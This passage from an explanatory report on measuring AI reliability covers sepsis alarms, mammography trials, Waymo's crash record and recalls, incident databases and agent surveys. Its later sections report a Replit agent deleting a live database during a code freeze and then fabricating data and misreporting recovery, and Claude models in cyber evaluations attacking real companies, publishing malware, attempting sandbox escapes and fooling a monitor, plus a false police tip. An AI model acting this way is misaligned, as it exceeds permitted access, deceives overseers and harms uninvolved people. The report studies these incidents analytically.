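The timing of the measurement explains much of the difference. Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before sepsis began. When they included scores from the next three hours, discrimination rose to 0.80, within the range that Epic had reported. By then, doctors have often ordered tests and antibiotics, which give the program strong clues. Including those hours therefore gives the program credit for recognising what doctors already suspect, although hospitals buy the alarm to learn of sepsis earlier.

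The program applied a fixed formula, so its failures were systematic, even if the alarms seemed erratic to a nurse on the ward.

In a Swedish trial of breast screening, by contrast, AI improved results in actual use. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms and one read the rest.

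Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI support also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The detection rate counts a cancer as missed if a doctor diagnosed it between one screening and the next. Screening with AI found 338 cancers and missed 82, while screening without it found 262 and missed 93. Most of the improvement in the detection rate came from finding more cancers at screening, since the rate would still have risen to 78% if the number of missed cancers had stayed at 93. The 12% fall in missed cancers was not statistically significant, and some of the additional cancers found at screening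 might never have harmed the women who had them.

Even so, AI support remained useful in the clinic, unlike the chatbots' knowledge, which lost its value when the public used the chatbots. One likely reason is that a mammogram contains everything the program needs in a standard form, so nobody has to decide which symptoms to mention. The radiologists also knew how to judge a suspicious mark, and they still decided which women to call back for more tests.

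Expert users are not enough, however. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse either way than the AI alone. The Swedish clinics added a program and also changed how they worked, using its risk score to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Part of the benefit therefore did not depend on a radiologist agreeing with the program about a particular image. Because the trial compared two complete ways of screening, it is good evidence about the whole arrangement but does not show how much each part contributed.

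### How to tell whether the system is erratic

Researchers can separate the causes of a gap between test scores and performance in use by changing one thing at a time. If experts regrade the same answers and disagree with the test's grades, the test is at fault. If a model does well with a complete description of a case but badly with what users typed, the loss came from the users or from how the model questioned them. If the model gives both good and bad answers to the same message, the model is inconsistent.

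In Bean and colleagues' study, each model answered each scenario 60 times, and about 5% of the answers named no relevant condition. So when the models had complete information, random variation in their answers could explain at most about five of the 60 percentage points between their scores and their users' scores.

The choice of response was less accurate but almost as consistent. When a language model played the patient, the researchers repeated each scenario ten times with each chatbot. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the simulated patient chose correctly every time or wrongly every time, so most of these failures were systematic.

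Real people vary their wording more than a simulated patient does, which can make a chatbot seem erratic. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The different wording may have caused the different advice, or either message might have received either answer. Finding out which would require sending each message again several times.

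*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 study, tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each. The models had to classify each case as needing emergency care, other medical care or self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time. The study also tried combining several answers to the same case into one recommendation.

Like retrying, taking the majority of several answers helps with random failures but not systematic ones. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on every case, the majority of nine independent answers will be right about 90% of the time.

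## Fleet records, incident databases and surveys

Few companies publish both how much people use an AI system and how often it fails. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, comes closest. It counts the miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, and US regulators require it to report crashes, so anyone can work out a crash rate. For most other AI systems, the public has only lists of failures and surveys of the people who build or use those systems.

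### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By September 2026, Waymo had analysed 271 million driverless miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo put the reduction at 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

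With 185 crashes, chance can't explain a gap that large. If the human figure is right, the true reduction is very probably between 79% and 85%. But the human figure is an estimate, and most of the uncertainty comes from it.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared crashes over the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in a 2025 study. They estimated the human crash rate by dividing the number of police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates by the miles people drive there. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the streets Waymo's cars use most. They also raised the human rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police. For Waymo, they counted every crash with a reported injury, whoever caused it.

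The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that people don't report roughly 32% of injury crashes to the police. If Waymo's 2026 figure corrects for these unreported crashes, removing the correction would lower the human rate to about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction to about 73%. Some correction is reasonable, since Waymo has to report minor injuries that a human driver might not mention. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the human rate were more than five times too high.

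It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare driverless taxis with. Police records include drivers who were drunk, exhausted or new to driving, and many who were in old cars. These records are the right comparison for estimating how many injuries driverless taxis prevent if they replace average drivers, but they are less useful for judging whether the taxis are safer than a sober taxi driver in a new car.

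Waymo also chooses when and where its cars drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. These limits are sensible, but if the crash rate for human drivers includes crashes in storms when Waymo's cars don't drive, the comparison is biased in Waymo's favour. Waymo's crash rate therefore describes the whole service, including its weather rules and the remote staff who help cars in difficulty, not only the software.

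The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This percentage may differ from Waymo's because the two analyses cover different mileage and don't count the same crashes.

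Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception to the overall result. Still, a group with no stake in Waymo also found a large safety advantage, so the company's choice of method is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

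The evidence is much weaker for deaths than for injuries. The 271 million miles are about as far as Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death just to show that it matches human drivers.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

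In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the construction zones, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo stopped freeway driving and updated the software to recognise such zones better, give them more priority and slow down when it suspected one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but Rivers counts three more incidents on 9 November, which suggests that the update was not enough.

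The dates are not entirely clear, however. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says three Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November. If these are the same three cars and that date is correct, they entered the closure before the update, so the incident is not evidence that the update failed.

On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Five days later, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the incidents had happened despite the restrictions and corrective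 measures that followed earlier incidents in May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, its second such pause of the year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on ordinary streets continued. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

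On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. The first was for a problem with closed freeway lanes, which still had no permanent fix at the end of the month. The second followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished the software update for that problem before filing the recall.

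### How a car can be safer on average and still fail

The entries into closed lanes caused no collisions or injuries, so they did not change Waymo's injury record. Even if some had caused injuries, the overall rate might hardly have changed. If one mile in 100,000 involved a closed lane, and Waymo's cars had 1,000 injury crashes per million of those miles, more than 200 times the human average, this would add only 0.01 to an overall rate of 0.7 per million miles.

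Freeways probably account for few of the 271 million miles, because Waymo's freeway service is new, covered fewer than half of its operating areas and shut down for about five weeks from May.

Software and people also tend to fail in different situations. A driverless car never gets drunk or looks at a phone, which prevents crashes on ordinary roads every day. But nearly every human driver understands an officer's raised hand or a line of cones, even in an unfamiliar arrangement. So the cars can do far better than people in common situations and worse in rare ones.

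Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV called them recurring. Both descriptions are defensible. The 24 entries in the spring and autumn combined were few for a fleet of thousands of cars, but the cars kept failing in the same kind of situation. The DMV was also concerned about people working in closed lanes, who could face a high risk if the cars are unusually likely to drive into those lanes, even if the fleet's average injury rate is low.

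### One fault in every car

Waymo's recall report for the spring incidents estimates that 100% of the 3,871 affected vehicles had the defect. They all ran the same software, so even a vehicle that had never driven into a construction zone could have done so in the same conditions.

If 50 human drivers passed a different freeway closure every night and misread closures 2% of the time, about one of them would enter the closed lanes on an average night. A driverless fleet of the same size would have the same average if it handled 49 out of 50 layouts perfectly and every car misread the remaining one, but all 50 entries would happen on the same night. The seven cars that entered closed lanes on 18 May and the five on 19 April look more like the second pattern, although other cars may have passed the same closures safely.

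Shared faults also make mileage less informative, much as repeated runs of one task add little to a test. Seeing a thousand cars handle one kind of road closure correctly doesn't show how the fleet will handle a closure with a different layout.

The clearest example of a shared fault involved school buses, which American drivers generally may not pass while their red lights are flashing. Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. After the update, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the cars drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

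The old feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method was meant to be an improvement. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, a change in one part of the software activated a dormant fault in another. The failure would have looked intermittent to an onlooker, because most cars presumably stopped and remained stopped, but it depended on the software classifying the car as blocking the bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

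Sharing software also has an advantage, since one repair can reach every car. Waymo began installing its fix on 5 November 2025 and finished within two weeks, as quickly as the fault had spread and far faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers.

Whether the repair worked is disputed. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing it after cars continued to pass stopped school buses. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, and that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026.

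These figures show that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the fix, but not how much the fix helped. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, so there was more time for incidents after the fix than before it. To compare the two periods, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus in each. The later incidents could also have had a different cause.

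### What incident databases contain

Waymo's mileage can be used to calculate how often its cars crash per mile, but not how often they fail when they encounter a closed lane or a school bus, because it doesn't count those encounters. AI incident databases usually don't record how much the systems were used, so failure rates usually can't be calculated from them.

The best-known incident database is the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Each entry covers an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors write a short description, list the organisations and people involved, and link to reports, most of them news articles. The database is therefore useful for finding out what kinds of failure have happened and whether a new one resembles an old one.

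Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. This increase doesn't show that AI systems became less reliable. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by more than a fifth. Journalists may also have become more interested in the subject, or editors may have processed more submissions.

Many entries in incident databases involve systems that did what their users wanted, such as a voice generator that a criminal used to impersonate someone's daughter. A chatbot that gets a figure wrong in a spreadsheet, however, will almost never make the news, even if this happens thousands of times a day. The databases therefore overrepresent dramatic events relative to the small mistakes that make up most people's experience of unreliable AI.

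Incident databases are particularly poor at identifying intermittent failures. A news story rarely gives the exact input, model version and settings, and without these nobody can repeat the request to see whether the failure was random or systematic.

### Medical-device recalls

Records of medical devices are more systematic because manufacturers are legally required to report problems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes recalls with the product, the manufacturer, the reason and a class that reflects how much harm the defect could do. A recall does not always require hospitals to return the device, since the manufacturer can often correct the software in place.

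*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

About 6% of the devices had at least one recall, but this is a share of products, so a scanner that a thousand hospitals use every day counts the same as a program that hardly anyone has bought. Defects are more likely to be found in widely used products, so a device without recalls may be reliable or just little used. A recall of an AI-enabled scanner may also have nothing to do with AI, for instance if a mechanical part is loose.

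The FDA also collects reports of individual injuries and malfunctions, but warns that these cannot establish how often a problem occurs. In 2025, Babic and colleagues studied the reports for about 950 AI devices and found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all of them. Those products are very unlikely to have had nearly all the failures. An AI program that misses a tumour may leave no sign that anything went wrong, and even if a doctor later finds the tumour, perhaps nobody will connect it with the program.

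### How builders deal with unreliable agents

Surveys can capture some ordinary failures that never enter a database. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, from late 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who work on AI agents and interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents. Reliability was the biggest difficulty in development, largely because teams found it hard to ensure, or even check, that an agent's results were correct.

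Most teams responded by giving their agents little freedom. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Fewer mistakes can accumulate in a short run, and a person who checks the work after ten steps can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

In 74% of cases, teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Evaluation here includes experts grading samples during development, so a person didn't necessarily approve every answer. This reliance on people is consistent with METR's finding that maintainers rejected much of the code they were asked to review, even though it had passed automatic tests.

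These practices make it hard to infer an agent's reliability from a company's use of it, since the people who check its work may be catching many of its mistakes.

The sample is also far from random. People chose whether to take part, and the interviews covered teams that had deployed an agent, so companies that gave up because theirs was too unreliable are probably underrepresented. Agents have improved a lot since 2025, and some teams may now allow them many more steps. The survey is good evidence that unreliability affected how teams built products, but it does not measure a failure rate.

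### What users complain about

Programmers are useful to survey because they often discover quickly that an answer is wrong. In Stack Overflow's 2025 *Developer Survey*, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. The most common frustration, which 66% mentioned, was answers that were almost right. Such answers can be more trouble than obvious failures, because a programmer may have to find the mistake before deciding whether the rest is usable.

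The largest survey is Anthropic's *What 81,000 People Want from AI*, from 2026. Anthropic invited Claude users to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part. When asked what worried them about AI, about 27% mentioned unreliability, such as false statements and invented sources. This was the most common concern, ahead of the effect on jobs and the loss of human independence, at about 22% each.

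With so many participants, random sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points. The bias from who took part could be much larger, and a bigger sample would not reduce it. All the participants already used Claude and were willing to discuss AI with an AI system. People who had given up on chatbots because of their mistakes would be missing, which could make unreliability look less important than it is. The sample could also have the opposite effect, because regular users have more opportunities to notice mistakes than people who know AI mainly from the news, who might worry more about jobs.

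A language model also sorted the answers into categories, so the ranking depends partly on where the category boundaries fall. The 27% is the share of people who raised the subject, not the share of Claude's answers that were wrong. People may mention one serious mistake in a thousand answers, or may get a wrong answer every day and never notice.

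## Reports of single failures

A detailed report on a single failure can trace step by step how it came about, which crash rates and surveys can't do. It may also help to decide between three explanations. The failure may have been random, so that the same system in the same position would usually have done something else. The situation may have made the failure almost inevitable for any system. Or the system may have been consistently disposed to behave that way, but in situations that rarely arose. The best way to tell these apart is to put the system back at the same point and run it again.

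### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using a programming agent from the company Replit to build an app, a front end for a database of business contacts. Lemkin had founded SaaStr, an online community for people who start business-software companies. After more than a week's work, he told the agent to freeze the code. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to show every proposed change before making it.

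The agent deleted the live database anyway. It also fabricated test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, and told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion.

The freeze seems to have been only an instruction in the conversation, because the agent could still run commands that changed live data. Either a separate development database or a setting that blocked changes during the freeze would have protected the live data.

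Lemkin noticed the loss within about a day, but finding out whether it was permanent was harder. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that reversed database changes, although Lemkin seemed to believe the agent's claim that nothing could be done. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data, but the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the loss as permanent. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company introduced separate databases and safer rollbacks.

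In his post about the deletion, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin complains that the service was "constantly ignoring code freezes". If so, it regularly disobeyed freezes, and chance or circumstances determined when this would do serious damage. Most of the forbidden edits would have been easy to reverse. This is only a plausible reading, since it rests on one angry customer's account and no published experiment has replayed the session.

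The agent's explanation to Lemkin, that it had "panicked", is little help in finding the cause of the failure. A language model generates explanations of its past actions in the same way as any other text, and they need not match what caused those actions.

### Real targets in simulated exercises

Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computer systems before it releases them. In one common exercise, the model has to break into a machine inside a closed simulation and retrieve a hidden piece of information. A contractor called Irregular built some of these exercises. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open, and in seven runs Claude broke into real systems. Anthropic assessed these runs in September 2026, grouping them into four incidents:

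- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Claude used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
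- An unreleased research model entered an unrelated company's system, then recognised that the company was real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took control of an outside party's machine and read one person's private information.

There were other unusual conditions besides the open connection. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions on its proper target without success. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work because of another misconfiguration, and it tried seven more times. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

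Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account, lists several checks that could have caught the problem. Anthropic and Irregular could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the runs live, or read the records more thoroughly afterwards. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which left plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks because the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do without them.

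Detection took months. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, and found three of the incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. The search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January and came to light in August. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

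According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a run if a model tests the limits of its closed environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also set requirements for outside contractors and added similar situations to its pre-release tests, which had previously never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

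### Whether the models were simply misinformed

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their aims and conduct match what people want). The models had been told they were in a simulation and, in Anthropic's account, "arguably reasonably" believed it. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that reading and said the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

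Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet was real. It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. When security scanners installed the software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

To check whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly said it saw such signs after only 1% of its actions. Part of that gap could be reasonable, since anyone told in advance that a system isn't real will discount signs that it is.

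In a second experiment, Anthropic returned Mythos 5 to the point where it was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. Mentions that it might be real rose from about 11% of reruns to 88%, but the share in which the model went ahead stayed at about 45%, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain its behaviour. The model did abandon its original route after receiving an explicit message that the system was live on the public internet.

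Outside commentators have put more weight on the faulty environment. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos the day after the first report, treated the incidents mainly as a failure of containment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* took a similar view after the September assessment, saying that the environment had accidentally given the model false information, "and the model believed it". Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

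The dispute is over whether the models' conduct needs further explanation. Opus 4.7's conduct clearly does, because the model wrote that it had reached a real website with real users, but assumed that the exercise covered the site and almost never checked. Anthropic's case is weaker where it relies on readings of the models' internal activity, which the company calls inconclusive. Anthropic also used language models to grade most of the results. It has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

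### What happened when Anthropic reran the incidents

The research model's decision to stop turned out to be largely luck, though Anthropic had cited it in July as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. When researchers reran the model from the point where it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know how likely the model was to stop later. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance, it would have needed about 120 more actions to reach a 50% chance of stopping, but if its decisions were closely linked, it might have gone on indefinitely.

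The models' behavior also depended on the situation. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns with the record unchanged. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. When the research model had a working command for ending an impossible task and a promise of no penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of losing its target.

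However, instructions quickly lost their effect. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Anthropic tested eight models in new simulated scenarios to look for differences in disposition. One was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Others were software tasks that the models couldn't finish without testing or breaking out of a sandbox, a closed area meant to contain them.

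| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models behaved too differently for the situation alone to have caused the harm. Mythos 5 did worst in the hacking exercise. Anthropic describes it as the worst performer throughout, but Anthropic's own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 did worse in the sandbox tasks. The differences between models matter more than the exact percentages, because the program running the scenarios actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever a model did severe harm in the hacking exercise, it had also correctly described at least part of the scene as fake.

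Mythos 5 seems to have had a fairly consistent disposition that ordinary use rarely brings out. Its training may be part of the cause. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now considers that choice a mistake.

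### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, got around limits on its web access, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions did not prohibit submitting forms. On 18 July, Claude worked on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia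 that had a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

A rule against submitting forms would have prevented the false tip, as would a copy of the page cut off from the real site. The only check that worked was at the receiving end, where the tip was marked as spam and never forwarded to the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour, and is changing its training.

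Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. That label doesn't fit the false tip very well, because nothing was stopping Haiku. Filling in a form is an obvious example task for a page that has one, and the model seems not to have considered what the form was for. The instructions also didn't capture what the testers wanted, much like the Terminal-Bench task that didn't specify where to save a file.

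Haiku's response may not have been random, even though the page was chosen at random. If Haiku fills in every form of this kind, the failure is systematic, like the customer service agent's mishandling of "end my plan", and seems like a one-off only because such pages are rare. To find out, testers would have to show Haiku many similar pages, several times each.

### How small faults combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a classic explanation of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that when a system's parts interact in complex ways, several small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, each event leads to the next too quickly or too rigidly for anyone to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system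 is built, even if they are rare.

The first half of this account fits Anthropic's incidents well. An open connection does little harm if the model has a target it can reach, and an impossible task does little harm if the model can give up. A real company can share a fictional company's name without consequence if the simulation is closed. Anthropic's server problems in 2025 were similar, since removing one workaround exposed an older bug.

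Tight coupling fits those runs less well, because a person watching any of them would have had hours to stop it. The Replit case is closer to what Perrow had in mind, since the deletion took effect as soon as the agent ran the command.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure to control a system, which can happen even if no part of it breaks. Whoever controls a process, whether a person or a computer, acts on a model of the process's state, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs and the software both worked as designed, but the software treated a signal from the unfolding legs as a sign that the craft had landed, and so shut off the engines.

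In Anthropic's exercises, Claude, Anthropic's staff and Irregular all started with the wrong assumption that the internet was out of reach. The error could also spread to the safeguards. When Anthropic tested one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Claude's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

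Estimates of how well layers of protection work need to account for shared causes of failure. If five independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all five will fail together once in 100,000 times. If a shared mistake disables three of them one time in ten, and the other two still fail independently at the same rate, all five will fail together about once in a thousand times.

Leveson also argues that organisations under pressure tend to drift towards greater risk through decisions that each seem sensible at the time. Anthropic's choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5 is a good example. But both theories are better at explaining an accident afterwards than at predicting the next one, because almost any large organisation has misconfigured systems and overworked reviewers, and most of the time no accident follows.

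### Why cases don't give a failure rate

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. It can also show how it happened, so engineers know what to test. Anthropic gives this as the purpose of its case studies of simulated misbehaviour, and it has turned the 2026 incidents into standard tests. Investigators can still misread how a failure happened, as Anthropic did before it changed its mind between July and September. The reruns corrected that mistake, but few case reports include any.

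The measured frequency depends almost entirely on which runs or records the cases are counted against. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. Its wider search covered 481 million records of all kinds and confirmed seven, or one in 69 million. In the simulated exercise designed to bring out the behaviour, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs. None of these numbers is the rate in ordinary use, because Anthropic doesn't know how often users give Claude an impossible task with unclear limits. The same problem applies to Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes.

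A small number of reports also does not mean that such failures are rare, because some go unnoticed. Lemkin noticed that a database was missing because he was using it every day. The police and the two companies that Anthropic reached in July did not know that anything had happened until Anthropic told them.

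## How much reliability different uses need, and what raises it

The harm a system does in a year is roughly

uses × failure rate × share of failures that nobody catches in time × harm per failure.

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 refunds a year and its owner can accept losses of $10,000. If a wrong refund costs $20 and nobody checks, the agent can fail on at most 0.5% of refunds. If staff catch nine in ten of the mistakes before any money is paid out, it can fail on 5%. If each failure instead exposes a customer's bank details and costs $10,000, the limit without checks is one in 100,000. This calculation works less well for a failure that would bankrupt the owner or kill someone, because a single failure can be unacceptable even when the average loss is acceptable.

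### Flight controls and coding assistants

Aviation has one of the strictest targets. As Rabanser and colleagues note, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That number originally came from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed new aircraft one such accident in 10 million hours, assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among those failures. The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure without a number, as one that nobody expects to happen during the working life of all the aircraft of one type.

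The targets are looser for less harmful failures. European rules for air taxis allow a minor failure once in a thousand flight hours, a million times as often as a catastrophic one, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

A coding assistant can be far less reliable and still be useful if a programmer checks its work. Suppose the programmer needs an hour to write a change and ten minutes to check one. If the check catches every bad change and the programmer rewrites those from scratch, the assistant saves time as long as it succeeds more than one time in six. If checking takes 50 minutes, it has to succeed more than five times in six. So an assistant may be useful for a web page, where mistakes are easy to see, and a waste of time for encryption code.

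Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which shares several authors with the agent reliability study, estimates that agents working without human review in critical infrastructure will need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. It added in March 2026 that no agent came close. The range is a judgement, and it is wide: an agent at the low end would fail 100 times as often as one at the high end. The right figure also depends on the number of uses, since an agent that takes a million actions a day would still fail ten times a day at 99.999%.

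### A 96% success rate on a production line

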